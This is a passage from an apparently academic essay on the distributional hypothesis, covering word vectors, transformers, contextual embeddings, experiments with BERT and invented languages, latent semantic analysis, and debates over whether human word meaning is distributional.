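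As with word2vec, the equation is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions. The errors that result when they have too few are called the "softmax bottleneck". A more serious problem is that counting cannot give a useful estimate of p(w | c) when c is long. A passage of five hundred words almost certainly occurs only once in the corpus, followed by one particular word, so counting would give that word a probability of 1 and every other word 0. A model that reached this optimum would have memorized its corpus and would be no use for new text. In the equation, p(w | c) should be the probability that people would continue the passage with w, which the model has to estimate from other passages. The equation specifies the ideal score, but not how a model could arrive at it for a passage that nobody has written before.

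### An ordered passage instead of a bag of words

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) shows how much a long context adds to the pairwise associations in a PMI table. It splits the log-probability of the next word into the word's overall frequency plus one PMI term for each earlier word, working backwards from the nearest:

log p(xₜ | c) = log p(xₜ) + PMI(xₜ; xₜ₋₁) + PMI(xₜ; xₜ₋₂ | xₜ₋₁) + …

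Every term after the first PMI is conditional (the bar means "given"). It measures what one more word adds once the model already has the words that follow it. With invented figures for *vet*:

| Preceding words | Probability of *vet* | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 10,000 | |
| *the* | 1 in 2,000 | 5 times |
| *to the* | 1 in 500 | 4 times |
| *dog to the* | 1 in 5 | 100 times |

The logarithms of the last column are the PMI terms. The factor of 100 is for *dog* followed by *to the*, and no table of word pairs contains it. The split holds for any set of probabilities, so it is not evidence that a model calculates this way, but it does show that ordinary PMI covers only the beginning of a long series.

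A language model needs some way to compute the rest from its parts, and in nearly all current models that is the transformer, a type of network built around an operation called self-attention. The model first looks up a static vector for each token, in a table much like word2vec's, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer the model gives every token i a set of weights over the tokens j that it can draw on:

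aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

The "query" qᵢ and the "key" kⱼ are short vectors that the layer computes from the tokens' current vectors, and the formula leaves out a scaling constant. The layer uses these weights to average information from the other tokens and adds the result to token i's own vector. Because training determines how the layer computes queries and keys, the layer can learn to give a verb's subject ten words back a large weight and the words in between almost no weight. The last token's vector after the last layer is h(c). A bag of words represents "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" identically, whereas a transformer computes a different context vector for each.

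### A vector for each occurrence

This process gives every occurrence of a word its own vector. In a static model, *mouse* has a single vector, which sentences about cheese and sentences about keyboards pull in different directions. An analyst could add the static vector of *ran* or *broke* to bring out one sense. A contextual model does something similar on its own, but how it does this depends on the direction in which it processes text.

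BERT, a 2018 transformer, learned to predict blanked-out words from the text on both sides, a task called masked language modelling. Its vector for *mouse* can therefore reflect the verb, and should lie nearer to the vectors for animals in "a mouse ran" and nearer to those for devices in "a mouse broke". The models behind chatbots process text from left to right. Their vector at *mouse* is the same in both sentences because the words up to that point are identical. The difference first appears in the vector at the verb, which combines *ran* or *broke* with the preceding words and makes different continuations likely, perhaps "under the sofa" or "so I ordered another". If an earlier sentence had mentioned a laptop, the vector at *mouse* would already reflect it.

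The evidence that these vectors capture word senses is mostly good. *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning* (Pavlick, 2022) reviews studies in which contextual vectors, without training on the task, were about as good as the best specialized programs at telling word senses apart. Nair and colleagues found that distances between the vectors correlate well with human judgements of how related the senses are. Unrelated senses, such as the *bank* of a river and a financial *bank*, lie further apart than related ones, such as *chicken* the animal and *chicken* the meat.

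The vectors also reflect things that have little to do with word sense. Mickus and colleagues (2020), discussed by Pavlick, found that a quarter of word occurrences in BERT clustered as though they belonged to a different word. Differences in sense explain some of this, but much of it is an artefact, since the vectors also reflected whether a word was in the first or second of the two sentences BERT received together. In another study, BERT separated *arms* in "swooped up into her arms" from *arms* in a sentence about handcuffs, apparently because one passage is pleasant and the other is not. Pavlick leaves open whether that is a defect or a better account of human word meaning than a dictionary's numbered senses.

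Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, gave RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, sentences one word at a time and measured how far a given token's vector moved at each step. Their main test used garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which lead readers into a wrong analysis that a later word overturns. The vectors shifted sharply near the word that forces the reanalysis. A classifier could distinguish garden-path sentences from unambiguous counterparts almost perfectly, but failed when the researchers scrambled the order of the steps. Older models use static vectors, which do not change with context, so they show no comparable movement.

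Pavlick contrasts deep learning with traditional distributional semantics, which worked from the bottom up. Researchers first built word vectors, then looked for explicit rules to combine them into sentence meanings, for example by representing nouns as vectors and adjectives as matrices that transform them. These systems never worked outside toy settings, and simply adding the word vectors usually did better. Deep learning works from the top down. Models are trained to process whole sentences, and whatever they represent about words and grammar emerges along the way. Both approaches derive meaning from use, but Pavlick regards the newer one as a fundamentally new model of how words mean and combine. She adds that the newer models are vastly larger, which makes it hard to tell whether they represent language better or just memorize more co-occurrences.

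### What the hypothesis explains

Experiments can partly test whether distributions explain the abilities of these models. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues pretrained masked models on sentences with randomly shuffled words. After fine-tuning (brief further training on a particular task), the models still did well on many language tasks. Sinha and colleagues concluded that masked models succeed almost entirely because they capture higher-order co-occurrence statistics, with little contribution from syntax. According to Mickus, the same work also found that a model needs some information about word position to do well, so the result does not show that these models treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

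Chiang and Yogatama (2023) tested the idea more directly in *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits of Masked Language Model Pretraining*. They invented a language in which two synonyms, a and b, express each meaning, and generated sequences of meanings with two different random processes. In one corpus, they chose between a and b by chance each time, so synonyms had the same contexts, as the hypothesis predicts. In the other, sequences from the first process always used the a-words and sequences from the second always used the b-words, so synonyms had different contexts. They pretrained one transformer on each corpus and then fine-tuned both to recognize certain patterns of meanings.

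When the fine-tuning examples mixed a-words from the first process with b-words from the second, the model whose synonyms had shared contexts learned faster. It could apply what it learned from a-words to b-words, while the other model had to learn the task separately for each set. This supports the hypothesis, at least as an account of why pretrained models need fewer examples.

Generalization to new kinds of data gave a mixed result:

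| Fine-tuned on a-words from the first process, tested on | Synonyms shared contexts | Synonyms had different contexts |
|---|---|---|
| b-words (new vocabulary) | Generalized, but less as fine-tuning went on | Did not generalize |
| a-words from the second process (new combinations of meanings) | Better than no pretraining | Equally good |

Pretraining helped both models handle new combinations of meanings (lower row), but shared contexts for synonyms added nothing, so something else about masked pretraining must be responsible. Chiang and Yogatama also tried static CBOW vectors, which helped a good deal with the new vocabulary but only slightly with the new combinations.

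They then fine-tuned a real BERT model either to judge whether film reviews are positive or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They replaced a word, phrase or sentence with a paraphrase and measured how much the fine-tuned model's answer changed. To test whether pretraining had taught BERT that the two expressions were equivalent, they also measured how differently the model filled a blank next to each one before fine-tuning. If the hypothesis explained BERT's generalization, the two measures should rise and fall together, but their correlation was below 0.15 for both tasks.

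That figure is weaker evidence than the results from the invented language. A single blank is a crude measure of what BERT has learned about an expression, and a noisy measure lowers a correlation even where a real connection exists. Chiang and Yogatama acknowledge that they considered only one blank at a time, only synonymy and only small models, and left large models for later work. Still, the controlled experiment identifies a benefit of pretraining that does not depend on synonyms having similar contexts. Both of their models learned only from distributions, so the training claim held for both, but the hypothesis explained only part of what they could do.

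### Whether the models represent only strings

The representation claim is the most disputed of the three, partly because critics of language models rely on it. In 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), which argues that these models inform linguistic theory without replacing it, together with commentaries by other researchers. In their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe an argument that they meet again and again and call it the String Statistics Strawman:

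1. Language is a system that generates sentences from structured representations.
2. Language models, like the Markov models of the 1950s, learn statistics from surface strings of words.
3. Chomsky established in 1957 that such statistics cannot characterize language.
4. Therefore language models do not model language.

A Markov model here predicts each word from the last few. Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and its reverse is not, although neither had ever occurred. He argued that such a model would therefore rule out both as equally remote from English. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call large language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and analyse strings of words, whereas human language depends on a system in the mind that generates hierarchical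 structures.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that this account of how the models learn could be true and the conclusion still false. Children also hear speech without diagrams of sentence structure, and nobody infers that they can only represent sounds. Probability is also compatible with hierarchy, since linguists have long used grammars that build nested phrases and assign a probability to each. This refutes the inference from training data to representation, but it does not show that any particular model has hierarchical representations, which they say is an empirical question.

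Some of the evidence comes from subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with *keys*, although *cabinet* is closer. A Markov model that looks back three words never reaches *keys*, and one that looks back further would fail if the phrase in between were longer. GPT-2, an early transformer, gave the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one in all but a few such cases. Researchers have also changed models' grammatical behaviour in predictable ways by intervening on their internal vectors. Futrell and Mahowald concede that the models' analyses can be wrong, and that an overly flexible method of inspecting them can find structure that is not there.

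One of their examples also bears on explanation. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions. The networks learned a rule based on word order, whereas English uses one based on sentence structure. Ahuja and colleagues later trained models on the same dataset with a different training objective, and these models learned the structural rule. Since the distributions in the data were identical, the difference must have come from how the models learned.

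A test with invented languages extends the question beyond grammar. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, gave five models written descriptions of fictional languages with no examples of correct output. (The title alludes to a 2021 description of language models as systems that stitch together word sequences without reference to meaning.) The researchers designed the rules so that following them would produce text unlike anything in ordinary corpora. Searches of eight large training corpora for strings from the prompts and answers found nothing relevant. Each model answered 50 times per rule.

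One group of tasks tested whether listing rare letter pairs in a prompt was enough to make models use them. The models wrote a story in ordinary English, an ordinary story after a prompt that listed rare letter pairs, and a story in a language built from those pairs. Rare pairs made up 0%, 0.2% and 57% of the typical GPT-4o story in these three conditions, respectively. If the models had only echoed their prompts, the last two figures would have been similar. In a second group of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every clause and mark it with *-qw*. When the prompt emphasised that the extra verb must be unrelated in meaning, all five models chose verbs less similar to their neighbours.

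The hardest tasks required translating while applying fifteen or more rules at once, such as a tense ending that means the past in one invented language and the future in the other. All five models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. In the hardest version, where the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, most of them did far worse. Median similarity to the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Alibaba's Qwen in reasoning mode, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

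Zimmerman and colleagues claim to have shown that these models have some abstraction from meaning, but not that the models understand as people do. This claim seems right. The five models were well behind the best of 2026, so their failures on the hardest rule are weak evidence about current systems. There is less evidence that next-token training alone produces this abstraction. Llama, the only one of the five not further trained to follow instructions, gave the weakest results, and its rare-letter stories were not reliably different from those it wrote after only seeing the letters.

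Zimmerman and colleagues also concede that everything a model does is pattern matching if patterns at any level of abstraction count. The claim that models represent only distributions likewise depends on how broadly "distributions" is defined. If it means regularities among nearby words, the evidence contradicts the claim. If it includes anything a learner could abstract from text, the claim excludes nothing, because even grammatical structure is then distributional.

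In their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Luca Capone and Alessandro Lenci defend a more specific version. They call language models "the most advanced product of distributional semantics", partly to point out a limitation. They argue that such models reproduce the stream of linguistic forms and attach meaning to those forms only as far as distributional statistics allow, whereas linguistics studies signs, which pair a form with a meaning. On this view, linguists cannot derive a theory of language by taking language models apart, because the models do not really map forms to meanings. Engineers could learn about aerodynamics from aeroplanes because aeroplanes really fly. Capone and Lenci would use language models to test theories that linguists have developed independently.

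They argue that the models write fluent grammar but have a weaker grasp of what language is used for, which they consider a necessary consequence of learning meaning from the co-occurrence of forms. This gap cannot show that the consequence is necessary, since it may shrink as models improve. The argument that form alone can never yield meaning needs separate support, and a later section examines it. Futrell and Mahowald quote the same phrase about distributional semantics but treat it as praise, because distributional models had long failed to combine words into structured wholes and a distributional learner can now largely do so. They allow that it may have learned to do this by learning the kind of formal structure that generative linguists describe. In that case, the models would have learned from distributional data but formed representations that distributional semantics did not predict.

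### Beyond the distribution of text

Most of this debate concerns pretrained models, but few people use a pretrained model in its raw form. Mickus's account, as he points out in a footnote, does not cover models trained with human feedback, such as ChatGPT. In that stage, people compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences and give each answer a score, or reward. They then adjust the language model to earn higher rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained version. The ideal result gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

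log P(y | x) = log P₀(y | x) + r(x, y) / β + a term for x

where P₀ is the pretrained model's probability, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The equation resembles the one for next-token training, but the reward comes from human judgement. Suppose the pretrained model gives a blunt answer 60% and a helpful one 40%, and only the helpful one earns a reward of 1. With β set to 1, the probabilities become 36% and 64%. The distribution of text still matters, through P₀, but it no longer determines the outcome.

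Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a mathematical problem or writes code, the program compares the answer with the solution or runs the tests, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The model can thus become more likely to use a correct method that hardly anyone has written down than to make a common mistake. This kind of training does not always improve a model's language. Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues, in another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, report that most attempts to train small models for successful communication have lowered their scores on linguistic tests.

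Many current models also process images and sound, which the network converts into vectors in the same space as its words. Text leaves out much of what speech carries. In writing, "Do you like coffee or tea?" may ask for a yes or no or for a choice between the two, but a speaker's intonation shows which is meant. Marianne de Heer Kloots and colleagues, who raise this example in the same set of commentaries, argue that adding speech components to a text model does not recover what text leaves out. They prefer models that learn from recordings alone, and report that such models pick up units like speech sounds and words without being given those categories. These models are still distributional, but they learn from the distribution of sounds.

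Tool use brings in information from outside the model and its training data. A model that can search the web, run a program or query a database receives the result as part of its context. If it passes a long multiplication to a calculator, the answer depends on arithmetic, even if the product has rarely appeared in any corpus. The model still predicts the next token from the context c in the same way, but tool results now supply part of c.

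A defender of the hypothesis could widen the notion of context to include some of this. Pavlick notes that distributional semantics is not restricted to neighbouring words, and that one could define distributions over what people see or feel when they use a word. Firth would have agreed, and so would Miller and Charles. The wider notion covers images and sound fairly naturally, but not rewards, because a reward is a judgement of whether an answer was good, and that judgement is not part of an expression's context, however broadly one defines context.

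## The argument that human word meaning is distributional

Large language models first learn about words from text because developers give them little else at that stage. People also see, touch and do things, so whether the sentences they hear and read help to form their word meanings is a separate question. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024) describe an old division over where words get their meaning. Scholars from Plato to Noam Chomsky and Ronald Langacker, a founder of cognitive linguistics, derive it from the mind, so that understanding a sentence about a cat depends on the listener's concept of cats. Others derive it from usage. The claim that human word meaning is distributional combines the two views, since it treats meaning as a representation in the mind and holds that usage helped to build it. This is the strong distributional hypothesis, and the usual argument for it goes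 as follows:

1. The contexts of words carry information about their meanings.
2. People keep track of regularities in the contexts they meet.
3. Vectors that a program computes from text match human behaviour, such as judgements of similarity.
4. Human semantic memory, the store of general knowledge about words and things, is therefore at least partly distributional.

A computer program can show that contexts carry information about meaning, without any experiment on people. If it sorts synonyms correctly after processing only text, the information must have been in the text. The claim that people track regularities needs psychological evidence. Infants can pick out recurring sequences of syllables from continuous speech, and adults pick up regularities in visual patterns and in practised skills. These findings show a general ability, but further experiments are needed to show that people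 use it to track which words occur together, and that they learn meaning from this, not only grammar. A model's match with human behaviour also has to hold on tasks it was not adjusted for.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. As with Miller and Charles's ratings, the match could arise even if people learned every meaning by seeing and handling things. To rule this out, researchers can change what people read while keeping their other experience constant, or study words for things people rarely experience outside language.

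### Landauer and Dumais on Plato's problem

The most influential case for the argument concerns words that children learn mainly from print. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, began with the puzzle of how older schoolchildren in the United States learn to understand 10 to 15 new words a day. The children must learn most of these words from reading, because the print they can read by the end of high school contains about four times as many different words as speech, and teachers directly explain at most about 100 words a year. But the average child reads for only about 21 minutes a day, or some 50 short paragraphs. When researchers tested children before and after they read school texts, the children's answers went from wrong to right for about one word per 20 paragraphs. At that rate, they would learn 2.5 words a day from reading, which leaves most of the growth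 unexplained.

Plato asked how people can know so much more than their experience seems to have taught them. He answered that they already have most of their knowledge and need only hints to complete it. Chomsky and his followers give a similar answer for language, arguing that what children hear is too poor to teach them a grammar or a vocabulary. Landauer and Dumais proposed instead that language contains vast numbers of weak relations among words, and that a learner who uses all of them together can infer much that no single passage teaches.

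They tested this with latent semantic analysis, which counts words by document and then compresses the table with singular value decomposition (SVD). Their corpus was an electronic encyclopedia for young students with 30,473 articles. They took up to 2,000 characters from the beginning of each article, which gave 4.6 million words in samples averaging about 151 words. The table had a column for each sample and a row for each of the 60,768 words that occurred in at least two samples. They added one to every count and took the logarithm, which they compared to ordinary learning curves, in which each repetition adds less than the one before. They then divided the result by the word's entropy, which is high for words spread evenly over the samples, so *the* carries little weight. Finally, they used SVD to reduce the table to about 300 dimensions.

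Landauer and Dumais regarded this reduction as the source of the model's power, and illustrated it with an example. Jack tells Jill that he estimates house A to be 5 units from both B and C, and B and C to be 8 units apart. Jill draws a triangle. Then Jack mentions that all three houses stand on one straight road. The two shorter distances should now add up to the longest, so Jill corrects the figures to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Knowing the right number of dimensions lets her use each estimate to improve the others. They supposed that speakers tend to choose words that lie close together in a mental space, and that a learner who fits the words into a space with about the same number of dimensions will best recover the similarities between words in the speakers' minds.

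The test consisted of 80 retired synonym questions from the TOEFL. Each question gave a word and four alternatives, and the model chose the alternative whose vector had the highest cosine with the word's vector. It got 51.5 questions right, or 64.4%. (The half point arose because the model received a quarter of a point, the value of a guess, on each of six questions where the encyclopedia lacked a necessary word.) Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 51.6, or 64.5%. The wrong alternatives that the model placed closest to the word also tended to be the ones applicants chose more often, with a correlation of 0.44 for the average question.

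After a correction for guessing, the model scored about 53% with 300 dimensions, 13% with two or three, and 16% with no compression at all. Landauer and Dumais concede that the peak is partly due to chance, since they tried many numbers of dimensions on the test itself, but scores stayed between 45% and 53% over a fairly broad range around 300. The tie with the applicants is less informative than it looks, because later models have scored 91% and even 100% on the same questions, and nobody knew how much English the applicants had read. A better comparison is how fast the model learns.

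### Learning from paragraphs that do not contain the word

To measure this, Landauer and Dumais replaced a test word with a nonsense word in a few of the samples where it occurred. If they did so in four samples, the model had met the nonsense word exactly four times, each time in natural surroundings. They varied the number of samples that contained the word, from an average of 2 to an average of 22, and the total number of samples, from 2,500 to 30,473. Instead of marking answers right or wrong, they calculated a score z for how far the correct alternative stood out from the three wrong ones. The results fitted this formula closely:

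z = 0.128 × log(0.076 T) × log(31.9 S)

T is the total number of samples and S is the number that contain the word. Because the formula multiplies the two logarithms, meeting a word raises z more for a learner who has read more other text. The formula also implies that z rises slightly when the learner reads a paragraph without the word.

A reader who has read 25,000 samples and met a certain word twice has a z of 0.758 for that word. A third encounter raises z to 0.832 and the chance of a correct answer by about 3 percentage points. Reading a paragraph without the word raises that chance by only about 7 in a million. But more than 11,000 different words occur exactly twice in a five-million-word corpus of children's reading, and the paragraph produces a similar gain for each of them, which adds up to about 0.08 of a word.

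Landauer and Dumais repeated this calculation for every level of frequency and added up the gains of a simulated seventh grader who reads 50 paragraphs a day:

| | Words gained per paragraph | Words gained per day |
|---|---|---|
| Model, words in the paragraph | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Model, all other words | 0.15 | 7.5 |
| Children, words in the paragraph | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Children, whole vocabulary | | 10–15 |

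The model's gain on words in the paragraph equals the gain researchers had measured in children, and its total gain reaches the lower end of children's actual vocabulary growth. Three quarters of that total comes from words not in the paragraph. If children learn in a similar way, the experiments missed most of their learning because they tested only words in the passage and counted only answers that changed from wrong to right.

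The calculation requires some generous assumptions. Landauer and Dumais derived the growth formula from an encyclopedia but applied it to word frequencies from school reading, and they had no direct measurement of such tiny improvements in children. They thought that, if anything, they had underestimated what a child could learn, because the model ignored word order, grammar, spelling and sound, and had no access to speech or to anything a child sees. This is a fair defence of the claim that text contains enough information, but it does not show that children use the information in this way, since they might use the extra sources instead.

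They offered two interpretations of their result. The conservative one is that ordinary usage contains a substantial part of the information that people need for vocabulary tests. The more radical one is that the mind extracts knowledge from experience, and not only knowledge of words, by a process like dimension reduction. They did not suppose that the brain performs SVD on a perfectly remembered table, only that it does something with roughly the same effect. The evidence strongly supports the conservative interpretation, but it mainly shows that the radical one is possible, since such a process would be enough to produce the observed growth. They limited their claim to have solved Plato's problem to "at least one case", learning from text which words are similar.

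### HAL and Lenci's division of labour

In 1996, Kevin Lund and Curt Burgess published another model of this kind, the Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL). HAL counts neighbouring words and gives closer ones more weight. In a five-word window, for instance, an adjacent word might add 5 to the count and the most distant one only 1. Lenci names HAL and latent semantic analysis as influential models that psychologists built for cognitive research. The two models count different contexts, yet both have had some success with human data, so that success is less likely to depend on one arbitrary choice. For the same reason, psychologists cannot tell from success alone which contexts people track.

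Lenci argues that if such models were right, the meaning of a word in memory would depend on its whole history of use. It would be a pattern over many contexts, with no fixed list of features, and words would differ in meaning by degrees.

Lenci then considers why many psychologists reject this picture. One of their strongest objections concerns reference, and he explains it using the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between inferential and referential competence. Inferential competence is knowing how words connect, for example that cats are animals and that illnesses can be cured. Referential competence is being able to name a thing that is present, or to pick out the right thing when someone names it. Someone can read many pages about aardvarks and still not recognise one at the zoo. Lenci accepts that a model trained on text can supply at most inferential competence, and that the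 models of the time supplied only part of it.

But Lenci denies that distributions therefore play no part in meaning. Embodied theories hold that concepts consist of stored perceptions and actions, which the mind partly reactivates when it understands a word. Lenci cites Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza, who argued in 2008 that the evidence for these theories also fits abstract concepts whose activation spreads to the sensory and motor systems. He adds that even if embodied theories are right about part of meaning, they need not be right about all of it, because hearing and reading language is also experience.

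Lenci proposes that language and bodily experience both contribute to word meaning, and that researchers should find out how the two combine. The balance may differ from word to word. People are unlikely to learn *walk* or *dog* without some sensory experience, but probably learn *society* and *idea* mostly through language. It may also differ within the meaning of one word, so that people learn from language that a lion is an animal and from perception what it looks like. An experiment by Lenci and Marco Baroni is consistent with this, because their distributional models had trouble with the parts of objects and with typical colours, such as yellow for bananas. Finally, the balance may depend on the mental process. Lawrence Barsalou and colleagues had suggested that people use word associations only for superficial processing and re-enact experience for deeper understanding. Lenci leaves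 open whether distributions also contribute to deeper understanding.

Landauer and Dumais had given language a larger role in word meaning. They thought that a few words need direct links to perception, but that people may infer the vast majority of what words refer to from experience with words alone. They noted that many well-read adults know that Buddha sat under a banyan tree without knowing what a banyan is. Lenci's more cautious position is easier to believe but harder to test, because almost any result is compatible with "partly" unless somebody says beforehand which words or which aspects of meaning come from language. His proposals about abstract words and colours are specific enough to test, but his proposal about mental processes is not.

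### Separating the theory from its implementations

Many objections to distributional models concern latent semantic analysis in particular, or its restriction to text. In *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective*, Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019) reviewed how the 1,000 most cited articles that cite Landauer and Dumais describe such models. They concluded that psychologists often mistake the limits of one program, or of its training data, for limits of the theory. The theory is that people infer word meanings from the contexts in which they meet the words, and each implementation of it uses a particular algorithm and corpus.

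For example, critics call latent semantic analysis an implausible model of learning because it processes the whole table at once. People learn meanings gradually, and those meanings keep changing, as those of *cloud* and *phone* have. The program could start again after each new sentence, but it would then have to keep every count, which defeats the purpose of compressing them. Günther and colleagues reply that other distributional models learn gradually. BEAGLE, which Michael Jones and Douglas Mewhort published in 2007, gives each word a random vector and adjusts it with every new piece of text. Word2vec also updates its vectors during training.

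They add that word2vec is mathematically equivalent to a standard psychological account of conditioning, the Rescorla–Wagner model. In that model, what an animal learns from an event is proportional to its surprise, the difference between what happened and what it expected. Word2vec's training rule has the same form. When the program meets a real pair of a word and a context, the size of the adjustment is proportional to

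1 − σ(w · c)

where σ(w · c) is its estimate of the probability that the pair is real. If the estimate is already 0.9, the factor is 0.1. If it is only 0.5, the factor is 0.5, so the program makes an adjustment five times as large, other things being equal.

Weighting the counts also has a parallel in learning theory. PMI gives *dog* and *bark* a higher value than the more frequent pair *dog* and *the*. Psychologists have likewise found that animals and people learn from how well one event predicts another, not simply from how often the two occur together.

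Günther and colleagues use these parallels to separate two levels of description that go back to the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level describes what a system works out, and the algorithmic level describes how. Levy and Goldberg proved that word2vec, which learns gradually, implicitly factorizes a PMI table. This suggests that a program that works on a whole table can describe the outcome of a gradual process. Latent semantic analysis could therefore be roughly right about what people learn from text but wrong about how they learn it.

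Their answer to the complaint that the models have no senses is similar. Researchers train the models on text because it is plentiful and comes in discrete units, but the theory allows other contexts. Landauer and Dumais had already suggested adding columns for pictures with and without rabbits, so that their model could learn which pictures go with *rabbit*. Since then, researchers have built models that combine text with images, sounds and smells. Günther and colleagues also argue that an embodied theory by Rolf Zwaan and Carol Madden is a distributional model if sights count as contexts. In that theory, the mind links traces of things that occur together, such as a dog and its leash, a dog and the word *dog*, or the words *dog* and *leash*.

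This reconciles the two camps but weakens the hypothesis. If any experience counts as a context, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that people learn meanings from things that occur together in their experience, which embodied theorists already believe. The two camps disagree about how much people learn from language in particular. A similar problem arises if defenders answer each objection with a different model. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a single model that learns gradually, takes in several kinds of experience and has dimensions that people can interpret. They think this is feasible because researchers have already combined these features in pairs.

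They also set out how to judge such a model. A theory counts as psychological because of what it tries to explain, and evidence decides whether it is a good one. A model of semantic memory should predict behaviour on many tasks it was not designed for, and it should neither fail where people succeed nor do far better than they do. By this standard, a perfect score on the TOEFL questions counts against a program as a model of the average applicant. Most existing models describe a whole population at once. According to Günther and colleagues, one study found typical models adequate only for highly literate people, as one would expect if what people read shapes what they know.

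Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What can language models tell us about human cognition*, defend a narrower form of the idea. They hold that people store the distributional relationships between words as one kind of knowledge, which helps them process meaning flexibly and efficiently. They think language models can reveal how language shapes this knowledge, provided that researchers make the models psychologically plausible.

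### Meanings in the text, not in the head

Sahlgren builds such models himself but does not think they describe minds. In his 2008 article he says that they capture "the meanings that are in the text", not the meanings in people's heads or out in the world. Two years earlier he had warned that what he calls the word-space model is not a psychologically realistic account of how people process meaning. It might become one if it included the world outside language, which he considered possible in principle, but only if researchers radically changed how they define and use context. He accepts that contexts carry information about meaning but rejects the conclusion about human memory.

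One reason to side with him is that a large corpus does not correspond to any one person's experience. Thousands of people wrote it, and nobody has read all of it. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, therefore trained separate models on separate corpora and treated each model as one speaker with a particular background. When compressing the models, they kept the dimensions that best reproduced a set of human similarity ratings, instead of the usual ones with the largest singular values. This nearly always improved the match to the ratings, and different dimensions encoded different kinds of similarity.

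A single corpus therefore contains several possible sets of meanings, and the researcher's choices partly determine which one a model learns. People also differ in their judgments of meaning. In one study that Kabbach and Herbelot cite, agreement between people who rated the similarity of word pairs ranged from 0.44 to 0.63, depending on the category. Kabbach and Herbelot conclude that speakers may communicate successfully without sharing the same concepts, as long as their concepts do not conflict. If so, a model of an entire corpus could at best approximate an average that no single speaker holds.

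Günther and colleagues reply to Sahlgren that the theory is about learners, however engineers use the programs. Sahlgren is right that any particular set of vectors describes how the writers of its source text used words. Vectors from an encyclopedia are evidence about readers only on the assumption that the readers' own experience of language resembles the encyclopedia in the relevant ways. Sahlgren's warning amounts to a demand that psychologists justify this assumption. Günther and colleagues largely agree, since they too want training data that reflect the experience of actual speakers.

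### Concepts as vectors

A more recent argument reaches a similar-sounding conclusion from different evidence. *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a human concept such as *accordion* or *seven* is a vector, or point, in a space with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions. On this view, a vector gets its meaning from its relations to other vectors and from the computations in which it takes part, not from its numbers in isolation.

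They call this kind of meaning conceptual role, and illustrate it with fractions. A computer that has only whole numbers can store 3/4 as the pair (3, 4). The 3 is the numerator only because of how the program uses it, for instance when it multiplies (3, 4) by (1, 2) and gets (3, 8). In the same way, someone understands *postage stamp* through its connections with letters, payment and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, had already argued that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this way.

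Part of the case for vectors comes from distributional models. Piantadosi and colleagues note that distances between word2vec vectors reproduce people's judgements of similarity. They also note that vectors in general can explain why people agree more quickly that a robin is a bird than that a goose is one, since the vector for *robin* can lie closer to the vector for *bird*. They use language models as evidence that vectors can support definitions and categories that people make up on the spot, such as presents for someone who has just published a book.

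Other parts of their case have nothing to do with text. The psychologist Roger Shepard computed vectors directly from people's judgements. He took ratings of how similar pairs of colours looked, placed the colours so that distances matched the ratings, and obtained a colour wheel. In vector symbolic architectures, a family of systems that perform logical operations on vectors, programmers often start with random vectors. To store the fact that George Washington was born in Virginia, such a system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry:

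| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Virginia | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Washington | (−1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Product (the stored fact) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Product divided by Washington | (1, −1, 1, 1) |

The last line is Virginia again, so the system has answered the question of where Washington was born. With long vectors, it can add many such facts together and still recover each one approximately. None of these vectors contains information about the contexts of words.

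Piantadosi and colleagues therefore share only part of the distributional argument. They too infer something about the mind from the match between vectors and human behaviour, but they do not need the claim that people track the contexts of words. The claim that contexts carry information about meaning is needed only where they rely on models trained on text. They draw a conclusion about the form of concepts and leave open where concepts come from. Their conclusion is bolder than Landauer and Dumais's in one respect, because it covers how the mind represents concepts as well as what it computes.

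The match with human behaviour is weaker evidence here than it was for latent semantic analysis. Piantadosi and colleagues stress that vectors, with suitable operations, can represent essentially any structure that psychologists have proposed, including lists, trees and logical formulas. A format that can represent anything will fit whatever people turn out to do, whereas a model that computes its vectors from a particular corpus can fail to match them. They also acknowledge that their two main examples are not yet compatible, because vector symbolic architectures often need unrelated vectors, while similarity judgements call for related vectors for related concepts.

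They suggest that the mind keeps one set of concept vectors and transforms it differently for different tasks, such as judging similarity, listing features, defining words and producing sentences. Learning would adjust the shared vectors until they worked well for all of these tasks, which could also include recognising things by sight. Language would then help shape the concept of a dog without being its only source, much as Lenci proposed. But someone who thinks children form the concept entirely by playing with dogs could also accept that it is a vector.

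## Tests against human judgements, reaction times and brain recordings

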